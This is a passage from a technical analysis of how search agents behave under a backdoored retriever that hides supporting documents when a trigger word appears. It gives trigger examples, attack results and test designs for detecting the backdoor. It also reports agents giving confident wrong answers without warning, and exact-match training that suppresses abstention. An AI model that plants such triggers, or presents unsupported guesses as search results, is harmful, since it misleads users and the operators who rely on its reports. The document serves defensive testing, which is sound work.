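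2. **Run the agent without its search tool.** Keep the model and the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. The result can vary greatly between agents that look equal with search. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 on the BrowseComp question set without tools and gained 28.5 points from searching, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 and gained 49.4. Their totals are only about three points apart, but the second agent has much more to lose from a bad retriever.

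3. **Run every question with both retrievers.** Use the same agent, collection, top-K and round limit. If the test inserts a suspected trigger, run both retrievers with and without it. Repeated attempts help because an agent may answer the same question differently each time. Zhao and colleagues averaged four attempts per question.

4. **Record which supporting documents the agent receives.** Recall is the number of supporting documents returned, divided by the number that exist for the question. Calculate it for each round and for the whole search. For questions that need two documents, also count how often the agent received both.

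5. **Split the results by wording.** Compare the two retrievers separately on questions that contain a given word, and do the same for topics and for questions with grammar mistakes, since earlier attacks used those as triggers.

For step 3, suppose that inserting a word lowers accuracy from 60% to 57% with the trusted retriever and from 59% to 33% with the suspect one. Accuracy falls 3 points with the trusted retriever and 26 with the suspect one, so the better estimate of the backdoor's effect is the difference, 23 points. Xu and colleagues' main table does not include accuracy with the trusted retriever and the inserted word, which is 57% in this example.

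Accuracy often rises and falls with recall. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) found that replacing BM25 with a stronger retriever improved recall and raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.12%. Even a model far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B therefore depends on its retriever.

Recall and accuracy should be measured separately. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), returning 20 results per search instead of five raised recall of the key documents by 8.6 points but changed accuracy by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5 to 6). The agents did not open the key pages any more often. If an agent sees only titles or snippets in the result list, the tester should also record which documents it opens.

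Recall can also understate what an agent found, because the list of supporting documents may omit other pages that state the same fact. An agent can then answer correctly from a good source and still have zero recall. Checking all the returned passages for the answer catches many of these cases, though a passage can contain the right name without supporting the answer.

Comparing recall and accuracy helps narrow down the cause of a drop in either. If recall collapses and accuracy falls to the closed-book level, suppression is the likely cause. If recall collapses but accuracy holds, the agent is probably relying on memory or on documents missing from the list. If accuracy falls while recall stays high, the retriever is still returning the evidence, and the cause may be the question's wording or misleading passages in the results.

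Splitting the results by wording requires enough questions in each group. Suppose 100 questions contain a certain word, and switching to the suspect retriever turns 30 right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 25 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. In a TriviaQA sample of 1,000 questions, only eight contain "author", which would be far too few.

Chandradevan and colleagues estimated uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which suits this design. The method draws questions at random from the test set 10,000 times, keeping both results for each question together, and recalculates the difference each time. A tester who checks 200 words at the usual 5% threshold should still expect about ten false alarms, so any suspicious word needs a second test on new questions.

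This procedure can find a trigger only if the trigger appears in the test questions. It might find "author" or "how", but it would probably miss "##" and could not show that a checkpoint has no backdoor.

Testing whether the agent withstands suppression is easier, because it doesn't require a backdoored checkpoint. The tester can place a filter after a trusted retriever to remove the supporting documents from every result list and replace them with unrelated passages from the same collection. Deleting the documents without replacing them would let related passages move up, which is less like this backdoor. Removing every supporting document may be harsher than a real backdoor, so the test is worth repeating with only some of them removed.

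## Whether the agent notices that documents are missing

A retriever that hides the supporting documents still returns K results, so the agent sees no error message or suspiciously short list. It can recognise the failure only by reading the passages and seeing that they don't answer the question. Nobody has measured how often agents do this under a suppression backdoor. In experiments that delete documents instead, agents often fail to notice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models tested, abstained on fewer than 3% of the questions that could not be answered from their index.

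### What counts as noticing

An agent's answer does not reveal everything the model recognised along the way, so a test has to rely on behaviour. Noticing here means the rise in abstention when the evidence is missing:

noticing = abstention rate with the evidence absent − abstention rate with the evidence present.

Evaluations should measure how often an agent abstains on the same questions with the relevant documents hidden and with them present. The second rate matters because some agents abstain often whatever they find. Yang and colleagues tested MADAM-RAG, a defence in which several model instances debate the retrieved documents. It abstained on 84.4% of questions when the passage with the answer was missing and on 76% when nothing was missing, a difference of only about eight points.

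This definition covers only what a user can see. An agent might recognise that its results are useless and still guess or answer from memory, and the rise in abstention would not capture this. Hedged answers are a borderline case. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the missing passage gave Colin Kaepernick's preferred childhood nickname. The Search-R1 agent tried three versions of the same query and then hedged without declining to answer. This counted as a wrong answer, although a user might have taken the hedge as a warning. Such replies seem to be rare. They made up about 1% of the wrong answers in Chandradevan and colleagues' index-hole test.

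An agent that uses up its searches has not necessarily noticed that documents are missing. Yang and colleagues examined AWA-RL, an agent whose training included a reward for abstaining. On the first of their two test sets, with the evidence deleted and a limit of four searches, it never explicitly declined to answer. It guessed wrongly in 26.8% of runs, hit a length limit in 13.6%, and asked for a fifth search in 59.6%. Counting every run without an answer as an abstention would give an abstention rate of 73%. When the researchers raised the limit to eight searches, the agent abstained in about 0.5% of runs.

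Agents also run out of searches when the documents are available. On an unaltered collection, Yang and colleagues asked Search-R1 where the composer of the song "A House Is Not a Motel" died. Search-R1 used all four searches on overlapping queries and returned no answer, although another agent found the composer's biography on its third search.

A fair test gives the agent an explicit way to decline and prompts it for a decision at the search limit. Chandradevan and colleagues instructed most of their agents to finish with "unknown" if they could not answer. After the eighth search, the test software prompted the agent for a final answer without suggesting one. Recording how many searches the agent had left when it abstained also helps, because abstaining early is better evidence that it noticed missing documents than abstaining at the limit.

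### Ten examples from the backdoor experiment

Xu and colleagues published ten pairs of searches using a suppression backdoor. In each pair, the agent answered a question as written and then with the word "author" inserted, using the same backdoored E5 checkpoint both times. The researchers had processed this checkpoint to make the backdoor harder to detect. The agent could search up to five times.

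| Question, abbreviated | Clean answer | Triggered answer | Searches, clean and triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeping title won by Schmeichel's father | World's Best Goalkeeper | No valid answer found | 2, 5 |
| What Arimondi's final battle secured | sovereignty | No valid answer found | 2, 5 |
| Gunn's 1996 adaptation of *Romeo and Juliet* | *Tromeo and Juliet* | No valid answer found | 1, 5 |
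| Author of *Empire of the Sun* | J. G. Ballard | No valid answer found | 1, 5 |
| The "Georgia Peach" | Ty Cobb | No valid answer found | 2, 5 |
| Company behind the group that made *2014 S/S* | YG Entertainment | JYP Entertainment | 2, 2 |
| Whether Morton or Richardson is older | Terry Richardson | Annie Morton | 2, 3 |
| Former name of the Catamounts' conference | North Atlantic Conference | Northeast-10 Conference | 2, 2 |
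| Bond film with a title song by Coolidge | *Octopussy* | *Never Say Never Again* | 1, 2 |
| Miss Greenwich Village of 1942 | Lauren Bacall | Marilyn Monroe | 1, 3 |

The first five triggered runs can't show whether the agent noticed that documents were missing. All five reached the search limit and ended with "No valid answer found", and the paper does not explain whether the agent wrote that or the test software supplied it when the searches ran out.

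In the other five pairs, the agent in the triggered run stopped with two or three searches left and gave a specific wrong answer, so by the behavioural definition it did not notice that documents were missing. A user who didn't already know the right answer would have no reason to doubt the wrong ones, which were plausible. *Never Say Never Again* is another Bond film, and Marilyn Monroe is another film star of the period. In two of the five pairs, the triggered run was no longer than the clean one, so an operator watching for unusually long searches would have missed both.

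The even split between giving up and answering wrongly comes from the researchers' choice of pairs in which the clean answer was right and the triggered one was not. They present these pairs to illustrate what can happen, not how often. Their paper defines a count of "No valid answer found" outputs but reports neither that count for any attack nor an abstention rate for clean questions. Without those two numbers, nobody can calculate from this experiment how often the agent notices that documents are missing.

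### Deleting the answer from the index

The closest measured evidence is the index-hole test by Chandradevan and colleagues. Agents answered each question twice, once with the full index and once with an index hole. The test used 257 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 300 bridge questions from HotpotQA.

Removing every passage that contains an answer is hard because Wikipedia states many facts in more than one place. The researchers began with 2,837 questions from Natural Questions and 5,918 from HotpotQA. They dropped questions whose answers string matching handles badly, such as yes, no or a year. They also required BM25 to rank a passage containing the answer in its top 20. Finally, they removed the articles known to contain the answer and kept the question only if none of the next 50 best passages contained it. This last rule cut Natural Questions from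 748 questions to 257 and HotpotQA from 1,634 to 783. They then sampled 300 of the remaining HotpotQA questions.

After the test, the researchers scanned all 266,969 passages that the agents had received in 127,791 searches of indexes from which articles had been deleted. No passage contained the answer or came from a deleted article, which confirms that the correct answers came from memory.

The selection favours facts that appear in few places, so an agent would find a second copy of the answer more often with ordinary questions.

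The table shows, in percentages, what the agents did when the answer was missing and the search tool behaved as usual. The last column is the remainder, which probably consists of runs without a final answer. The researchers score these as a fourth outcome but leave them out of their published table.

| Agent, questions | Abstained | Wrong | Correct from memory | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
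| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 15.2 | 79.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 12.3 | 84.3 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Natural Questions | 15.6 | 50.6 | 14.8 | 19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 40.7 | 48.7 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Natural Questions | 0.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, HotpotQA | 2.3 | 47.7 | 28.3 | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Natural Questions | 0.4 | 52.9 | 41.6 | 5.1 |
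| Claude Opus 5.5, HotpotQA | 2.0 | 49.7 | 41.3 | 7.0 |
| Search-R1, Natural Questions | 0.0 | 94.2 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Search-R1, HotpotQA | 0.0 | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Chandradevan and colleagues do not report how often the agents abstained with the full index, so the rise in abstention is unknown. It cannot exceed the abstention rate in the table, because the rate with the full index cannot be below zero. For Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Search-R1, noticing missing documents therefore raised abstention by at most 2.3 percentage points. Opus 5.5 abstained on one of the 257 Natural Questions items and six of the 300 HotpotQA items.

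The result for Sonnet 5.5 is the least certain because its remainder is so large. If all of those runs were failed attempts to decline, its ceiling would be 30 points on Natural Questions and 24 on HotpotQA. The paper does not describe these runs, so anyone testing Sonnet 5.5 should read a sample of them before concluding that it hardly ever notices missing documents.

One might defend the stronger models on the grounds that an agent that knows the answer has no reason to abstain. Opus 5.5 did answer more than 40% of the questions correctly without a supporting passage. The better comparison leaves those questions out and asks how often the agent abstained when it would otherwise have been wrong:

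abstained / (abstained + wrong).

Opus 5.5 abstained on under 1% of Natural Questions and about 4% of HotpotQA, while Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, abstained on 24% and 46%. Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 4.7% and 9.0%, more often than the Sonnet version that followed it. So operators should not expect upgrading to a more capable model to fix the problem. The new model may answer more questions correctly from memory, but it will give its wrong answers without a warning.

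The wrong-answer rates are upper limits, because string matching rejects some answers that a person would accept. Chandradevan and colleagues checked the scoring with a language model and found the abstention labels reliable.

In 65% of the wrong answers, the agent copied text from an irrelevant passage it had read. The agent can therefore cite a real document that contains its wrong answer, as with the architect of the later extension in the Tarnfield Library example. A citation check that looks only for the answer's words in the cited passage would approve it. The check also has to establish that the passage supports it as an answer to the question.

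The filter that catches leftover passages containing the answer removed something in 27% to 36% of the Claude models' searches, compared with 18% to 24% of Qwen's. The researchers think this is because Claude often searches for an answer it already suspects. An agent that searches mainly to confirm a guess may keep the guess when the search turns up nothing. That would fit the low abstention rates, though the experiment did not test it.

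Showing Qwen3-8B the retrieval scores with the passages does not seem to help. It abstained on 14.0% of Natural Questions items and 13.3% of HotpotQA items, almost the same as without the scores. When the tool reports outright that a search failed, Qwen3-8B readily declines to answer, while Opus 5.5 still mostly answers. This suggests that Qwen3-8B has trouble recognising a bad result list, while Opus 5.5 tends to answer despite one.

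Chandradevan and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers, *Agentic Abstention* and *HopRefusalBench*, as similarly finding that off-the-shelf agents rarely stop when there are no more answers to find.

### Comparing abstention with and without the evidence

Yang and colleagues did measure both halves of the definition. Before they applied their own training method, the models abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was deleted than when it was in place. After that training, deleting the evidence raised Llama-3.1-8B's abstention rate much more, from 25.0% to 52.5%.

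Their setup is closer to the backdoor experiment than the index-hole test is. It uses the same Wikipedia collection, a retriever from the E5 family and the top three passages per query. One of the models is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the basis of the agent in *Backdoor in the Loop*. The 1,114 questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and the agent can search four times. To delete the evidence, the researchers hid the passage that gives the answer. They then searched for the answer in several ways, checked the top 30 results each time, and hid any related passage that contained it. After up to four rounds, they discarded questions for which the answer still turned up.

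Abstention rates alone make the agents seem much better at noticing missing evidence than they are. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 49.2% of questions with deleted evidence, but its rate rose by 5 to 10 points when the evidence was deleted, which implies that it also abstained on roughly 39% to 44% of the same questions when the evidence was available. Search-R1, with a prompt that allowed it to decline, abstained on 30.2% of questions with the evidence and 36.6% without it, a rise of 6.4 points. With its own prompt, it almost never abstained. Llama-3.1-8B, without the researchers' training, abstained on just 5.0% of the questions with deleted evidence. How often an agent without that training abstains seems to depend heavily on the model and the prompt, and much less on whether the evidence is available.

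The 5 to 10 point difference probably understates how well the agents respond to what they read, because a passage can be in the index without reaching the agent. Even with nothing deleted, Qwen2.5-7B answered fewer than 20% of these questions correctly, so it may often have missed the key passage. When it did, abstaining was reasonable, but those abstentions raise the baseline rate and so narrow the difference.

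Let r be the share of runs on the intact index in which the agent receives the evidence, a its abstention rate when it does not receive the evidence, and b its rate when it does. If the agent reacts to missing evidence in the same way in both conditions, then

measured rise = a − [r × b + (1 − r) × a] = r × (a − b).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent receives the evidence in half of its intact runs (r = 0.5), and that it abstains on 60% of questions when the evidence is missing (a) and 20% when it is present (b). Deleting the evidence then raises the overall abstention rate from 40% to 60%, a measured rise of 20 points, although the agent's actual response to missing evidence is 40 points. If the agents tested by Yang and colleagues also received the evidence in half of their intact runs, their true response would be 10 to 20 points, which is still weak. A tester can avoid this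 problem by comparing runs according to whether the agent received the evidence, or by using only questions for which the trusted retriever returns it.

Yang and colleagues also show how training can remove abstention. Developers often train search agents with an exact-match reward, which gives one point for the reference answer and nothing for anything else. A wrong guess then scores the same as "I don't know", and since every training question has an answer, guessing can only help. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its abstention rate on questions with deleted evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps. The same kind of reward would explain why Search-R1 never abstained in the index-hole test. It is therefore worth finding out whether a search agent's training rewarded it for declining to answer.

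### Agents that act instead of answering

Some agents use what they find to issue refunds, send documents or change records. Mistakes in these actions can be harder to undo than a wrong answer. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark that tests whether such agents establish the necessary facts before they act. In one example, before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent must confirm that this particular charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. Looking up a different charge for the same amount does not meet this requirement.

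In 175 of the 656 cases, the agent should investigate and then take no action. Ten combinations of model and agent software did this correctly in 34.3% to 72.6% of them. The same agents scored 77.9% to 97.7% on 86 other cases, in which they only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait. GLM-5.2 in its ZCode software had the widest gap, with 97.7% on the judgments and 34.3% on the investigations. The two sets contain different cases, so the gap is not a precise measure, but it suggests that an agent's answer when asked whether the evidence is sufficient may be a poor predictor of what it will do on its own.

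These scores reflect more than how agents respond to missing evidence. An investigation may uncover a clear reason not to act, and an agent also fails if it stops before finishing the investigation. Lin and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which they controlled the available evidence. They found that agents may retrieve relevant information and then act even though the decisive piece is missing. This resembles the copied answers in the index-hole test, where the agent had information on the right subject and treated it as sufficient.

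Lin and colleagues also set a stricter standard than abstention. The agent should keep investigating if the missing fact is still obtainable, and stop only when the investigation leaves a necessary condition unmet or unresolved. A retriever backdoor leaves the documents in the collection, so an agent that abstains after one poor result list avoids a wrong answer but gives up too early.

### How far deletion stands in for a backdoor

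When relevant documents are deleted, the retriever returns other passages on the same subject, which contain many plausible names for the agent to copy. A backdoored retriever is instead trained to promote unrelated passages. An agent looking for an architect would find no obvious name to copy in a recipe, so it might notice that documents are missing more often than agents did in the deletion tests.

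The agent may not always notice that documents are missing. In the attack that promotes the Pavia Cathedral article, the agent answered "Leonardo da Vinci" to a question whose answer is "aglet", the tip of a shoelace, and "Pavia" when asked to name the site of a striding-lion panel from Babylon. These examples were selected, so they do not establish a rate, but they show that an agent sometimes answers even when its search results are absurd.

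Two of the wrong answers in the ten suppression examples, JYP Entertainment and *Never Say Never Again*, are the right kind of answer, and unrelated passages are unlikely to have supplied them. They may have come from the model's memory or from passages on the right subject that stayed in the top three. Xu and colleagues do not show the passages for these runs. If the backdoor often leaves passages on the right subject in place, the deletion experiments resemble the attack more closely than the training method implies.

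The experiments also differ in how much they remove. Chandradevan and colleagues removed every article known to contain the answer. Yang and colleagues hid the passage with the answer but left the articles that lead to it, so a search could go well until the last step. A backdoor might do either, depending on the question. In the Tarnfield example, an agent that has found Ines Mourad but not her biography has more reason to trust its search than one that has found only recipes and tide tables. Partial suppression may therefore be harder to notice than full suppression, but no experiment has compared them.

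Abstention is also a less complete measure when the documents still exist. An agent could become suspicious of the results, switch to a second search tool and find the right document. It would have noticed the problem, but its abstention rate would not rise. A tester should therefore check whether a supporting document eventually reached the agent, and count those runs separately from answers based on memory or guesswork.

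To measure the effect of the replacement passages, a tester can run the filter test from the previous section in three conditions: with the full results, with the supporting documents removed and the next-best passages moved up, and with the supporting documents replaced by unrelated passages. If agents abstain more in the third condition than in the second, the published deletion figures understate how often they would notice this backdoor. With 300 questions and abstention rates around 15%, the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of about six percentage points if the runs count as independent, so detecting a smaller effect would require more questions or repeated runs.

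## Whether the agent works around the gap

An agent that misses a supporting document can still reach the right answer by searching again with a different query or by answering from memory. When Xu and colleagues activated their backdoors, the agent searched more, but its answers still got much worse. Memory can supply some answers, mostly about well-known facts, but it is unreliable. In one test, six models that searched a collection without the evidence kept less than a quarter of the accuracy they had with no search tool.

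### More searching under a backdoor

Search agents alternate between retrieving and reasoning, so they can ignore a weakly relevant poisoned document and carry on with the user's question. This seems to give them an advantage over systems that retrieve only once, but it depends on the next search finding something better. The next search often can when an attacker has planted a few documents in a collection with a sound retriever, but a backdoored retriever can hide relevant documents from that search too.

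Xu and colleagues counted search rounds for two of their attacks, promoting the Pavia Cathedral article and prolonging the search. They did not publish average search lengths for the suppression attack, so the table is only indirect evidence about it. Each row compares clean and triggered questions run on the same backdoored checkpoint.

| Attack and questions | Rounds, clean | Rounds, triggered | EM, clean | EM, triggered |
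|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral article, HotpotQA, E5 | 2.22 | 3.00 | 44.6 | 19.2 |
| Cathedral article, HotpotQA, Contriever | 2.23 | 3.11 | 44.8 | 18.3 |
| Cathedral article, TriviaQA, E5 | 1.58 | 2.50 | 63.5 | 42.7 |
| Cathedral article, TriviaQA, Contriever | 1.61 | 2.56 | 64.1 | 40.9 |
| Strongest prolonged search, HotpotQA | 2.23 | 3.97 | 44.1 | 18.0 |
| Strongest prolonged search, TriviaQA | 1.52 | 2.85 | 75.5 | 53.1 |

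The cathedral attack made the agent search 35% to 59% more, although the attack's training rewarded the retriever only for returning the article. The agent apparently reacted to poor results by searching again, as one would want, but the extra searches didn't help enough.

In the last two rows, the agent nearly always stopped searching by choice, so the search limit does not explain its failures. The software allowed 100 searches per question, and no run came close to that. On HotpotQA, the agent stopped after four searches on average and answered 18% of the questions correctly.

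The extra searches also raise the operator's costs and make runs take longer. Under the strongest attack, the average run on HotpotQA grew from 1,482 to 2,683 accumulated tokens, and the average completion time rose by 80%. On TriviaQA, the text grew by 87% and the completion time rose by 126%. Xu and colleagues measured these times while the system processed many questions at once, so they do not show how long a single user would wait. Only six of 1,000 runs on HotpotQA and one of 1,000 on TriviaQA exceeded the agent's limit of 16,384 tokens.

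Like the loss in accuracy, the extra search rounds can be hard to notice in an average. When 0.8% of questions contain the trigger, an 88% rise in search rounds on those questions raises the overall average by only about 0.7%. The increase becomes serious if the trigger is common in the operator's own traffic, or if the attacker can submit many triggered questions.

These experiments do not show how many more questions the agent answered correctly because of the additional rounds. It might have done even worse if it had stopped after two searches. To find out, a tester can run the same triggered questions with limits of one, two, four and eight searches, and record how often the agent receives a supporting document within each limit.

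### Why another query may not help

Suppose each search has a chance p of returning a missing document, and the searches succeed or fail independently. After n searches, the chance that the agent has seen it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each new query has an independent 30% chance of finding the document (p = 0.3), four searches raise the chance of finding it to 76%.

A backdoor makes the searches fail together. Let b be the share of questions for which no query that the agent would write can bring the document back. The chance is now

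(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

If b is 0.8 and p is still 0.3 for the other questions, one search succeeds 6% of the time, four succeed 15% of the time, and even unlimited searching cannot exceed 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what to look for in the test with different search limits. If the share of questions with a supporting document levels off early and far below what a trusted retriever achieves, more searching won't close the gap.

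In the system Xu and colleagues tested, the trigger accompanies every query, however the agent words it, so rewording can help only if it moves the query vector enough to bring the supporting document back into the top-K despite the trigger.

This also limits how much a good guess helps the agent. In the Tarnfield Library example, the language model may remember that Ines Mourad was the architect and search for her childhood. With a sound retriever, that query would find her biography without the agent needing the missing history page. If the trigger is in the user's question and the system adds that question to every query, the backdoor can hide the biography too.

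Some systems leave out of later results any passage the agent has already seen. That would remove the cathedral article after the first round and free one of the three places. It would probably help less against suppression, because a large collection has plenty of unrelated passages to fill the list. Nobody has tested this feature with a backdoored retriever.

### When the evidence is still within reach

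Yang and colleagues' experiment with repeated false claims shows what further searching can do when the retriever works properly and a suitable query can still find the true source.

The table covers questions that each agent answered correctly before the researchers added the copies. All figures are percentages. "Adopted" means the agent switched to the false answer.

| Agent | Reached the source, one copy | Reached the source, eight copies | Adopted after reaching it, eight copies | Adopted without reaching it, eight copies |
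|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.6 | 20.1 | 30.8 | 69.7 |
| Trained with an exact-match reward | 72.0 | 31.2 | 33.7 | 81.9 |
| Trained with a penalty for wrong answers | 65.4 | 22.1 | 24.5 | 84.5 |

Among runs that reached the source, the agents adopted the false claim about as often with eight copies (25% to 34%) as with one (27% to 39%). The extra copies seem to mislead agents mostly by keeping them from reaching the source. However, the runs that reached the source may have had easier questions, which would confound the comparison.

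The copies also made the agents stop sooner. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the unaltered collection and about 1.9 with eight copies, whether the answer in the copies was true or false. One question was when the person who employed William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. Search-R1 searched once, received three passages that gave the year as 1890, and answered "1890". A second search, for Flannery's employer William Randolph Hearst, would have led to the correct year, 1887.

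Giving the agent a larger search budget barely helped, because it stopped searching once it had an answer it accepted. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit from four searches to eight, Search-R1's average number of searches rose from 1.94 to 2.02, and the share of runs that reached the source rose from 13.3% to 13.8%. These shares are lower than those in the table because they cover all questions.

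The researchers then made Search-R1 search at least three times, with passages it had already seen excluded from the results. It reached the source in 29.5% of runs, up from 14.0% with the exclusion alone. Accuracy rose much less, from 7.3% to 11.0%. Agents often used the extra searches to check the false answer. When asked who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile, for instance, Search-R1 found copies that named Tim Hanseroth and then searched for "Tim Hanseroth". It learned that he worked with Carlile and took that as confirmation, although Phil Hanseroth wrote the song.

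The content of an agent's searches mattered more than their number. An agent that Yang and colleagues had trained to look up intermediate names answered 16.7% of questions correctly, with an average of 2.81 searches. It did better than the Search-R1 agent with a three-search minimum, which averaged 3.18 searches.

Forcing a search can double the chance of reaching the evidence here because the retriever will return the source for a suitable query. It may help far less with a suppression backdoor, because even a suitable query can fail to return the source.

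### Why a long search is a poor sign of diligence

A long search may not be a thorough one. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents that often search dozens of times per question. All six used the same retriever, which had no backdoor, and the same collection of about 100,000 documents, which had no missing evidence. Human annotators had marked the relevant documents for 830 difficult questions.

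Recall in this table is the average share of the documents sufficient to derive the answer that appeared in the agent's results.

| Agent | Accuracy | Recall | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |

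Of the six agents, the most accurate ran the fewest searches and the least accurate ran the most. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of relevant documents found in the first 25 searches, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with 0.16 for the amount of text in the agent's context. Six agents are too few to give these figures much weight, but comparisons on the same question show a similar pattern. Agents that retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question were usually correct, while those that missed it almost never were.

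Agents tended to find the useful documents early in a run or not at all. Correct runs stopped soon after finding them, while incorrect runs went on much longer without finding the rest. Hard questions probably explain part of this, since they take longer and agents get them wrong more often. Even so, a long search is more often a sign that the agent is struggling than a way for it to avoid a wrong answer.

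Search counts are also hard to compare between agents because agents send different numbers of queries per turn. GLM 5.1 sent nearly two per turn on average, while gpt-oss-120b sent one. gpt-oss-120b made 1.6 times as many queries as GLM 5.1 but took 3.0 times as many turns.

An alert for unusually long searches will catch only some failures. The prolonged-search backdoor makes the agent search longer, but repeated false claims make it stop sooner. In two of the ten published suppression examples, the agent gave a wrong answer after the same number of searches as in the clean run.

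A limit on searches can still contain the extra searching. Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that stopping after 20 searches would have preserved 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy, assuming that runs that had already retrieved a sufficient document would have given the same answer. A real limit might reduce accuracy somewhat more. Systems with short searches, like the one Xu and colleagues attacked, could set the limit lower.

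More searching also cannot fix errors an agent makes after it has retrieved the evidence. For five of the six agents, 52% to 64% of errors came from runs that never retrieved a sufficient document, and the rest came from runs that retrieved one but failed to use it properly. Kimi K2.6 made slightly more errors of the second kind than the first, even though its accuracy was almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Someone investigating a suspected backdoor should separate the two kinds of error before blaming the retriever.

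### Whether memory survives a failed search

The agent's other way to work around the gap is to answer from memory. A failed search can make it abandon answers it would have gotten right without searching, so its closed-book score can overestimate how much memory will help.

*LiveBrowseComp* tested this with BrowseComp-Plus, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues also used. Each model first answered the questions without tools, then searched a collection from which the researchers had removed every document marked as evidence. The collection still contained irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which resemble useful results but do not support the answer. The scores below count a question as correct if at least one of four attempts was right.

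| Model | Closed-book | Search without the evidence | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 35% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 40% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 14% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 31% |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 | 24% |

Every model did worse with a search tool that could not find the evidence than with no search tool. The drop was largest for MiniMax M2.5, which had the highest accuracy without search.

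The researchers explain this by tracing the key information in each of the agents' queries to where it first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. The agents mostly came up with an idea and then searched for support. If they found none, they often rephrased the query, and they did not reliably return to a good answer they had started with.

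Useful results did not always change what the agents did, either. After a search returned a document that supported the answer, the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. The measurement covers four models and may miss evidence that influenced an agent without appearing in its text.

The lower scores may have other causes. A model without tools has little choice but to guess, while a model that has searched and found nothing may decline to answer or reach its length limit before it finishes. Both outcomes count as failures, even though declining is sensible when the evidence is missing. So the fall from 26.1 to 6.2 does not mean that misleading documents caused the models to abandon 20 correct answers in every 100.

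The index-hole test seems to contradict these results, because Opus 5.5 answered more than 40% of questions correctly from memory. Chandradevan and colleagues measured Opus's accuracy with the full index at 54.1% on Natural Questions and 58.3% on HotpotQA, so it kept more than 70% of its accuracy without the evidence. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, kept only about 13%.

But the two experiments measure memory against different baselines. *LiveBrowseComp* compares each model with its own closed-book score, while the index-hole test compares agents with and without the evidence. Chandradevan and colleagues mention closed-book prompts in their code, but they report no closed-book scores in their paper or its appendix. The published data would fit Opus answering 60% of the questions without a search tool and losing a third of those answers by searching, but they would also fit it losing none.

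The questions and searches also differ. A large model has likely learned many of the answers to Natural Questions. BrowseComp-Plus questions combine obscure clues and usually take a long search, which gives an agent more opportunities to abandon a correct guess. In the index-hole test, Opus made only two to three searches per question. Those searches returned ordinary Wikipedia passages, which may have been less misleading than a collection with deliberately chosen hard negatives. The experiments also had no models in common.

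It is unclear which result is closer to a suppression backdoor. The backdoor promotes unrelated passages, which may mislead the agent less than hard negatives do, but it also keeps the agent from confirming a correct guess. A direct test would take the questions an agent answers correctly without tools, run them with the trigger, and count how many answers stay correct. Comparing only overall scores is less informative, because an agent can lose some remembered answers while finding others in documents the backdoor fails to hide.

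Memory is least useful for new or private information. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions written to depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days, and every model tested scored below 2% without tools. An agent that searches a company's internal records would probably do no better without its retriever.

### Whether an unsupported correct answer is a success

From the user's point of view, an agent that correctly names the architect of a famous building from memory has coped with the bad retriever. *LiveBrowseComp* similarly argues that a robust agent should discount uninformative results and keep a plausible answer.

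Forbidding answers that the search results don't support can remove more correct answers than wrong ones. When Chandradevan and colleagues told Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" unless its search results contained supporting evidence, its abstention rate on Natural Questions rose by 21 points. Correct answers fell by 19 points and wrong answers by two. On HotpotQA, correct answers fell by 12 points and wrong answers by six.

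However, the user cannot tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. Without the evidence or that instruction, about 44% of Opus's answers on Natural Questions and about 45% on HotpotQA were correct, though string matching may slightly understate both figures. An answer with those odds could be useful if the agent says it is a guess, but it is dangerous if the agent presents it as the result of a successful search.

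Memory can also conflict with documents that the operator wants the agent to follow. If a company raises its refund limit from $100 to $150 and the agent misses the new policy, it may give the old limit from memory. Yang and colleagues tested something similar by changing the answer in the passage that contained it. Qwen2.5-7B gave the original answer to 17% and 19% of questions in their two test sets when the passage was intact, and the new answer to 8% and 10% after the edit. Memory may explain some of the difference, but other passages that still pointed to the original answer could also have contributed.

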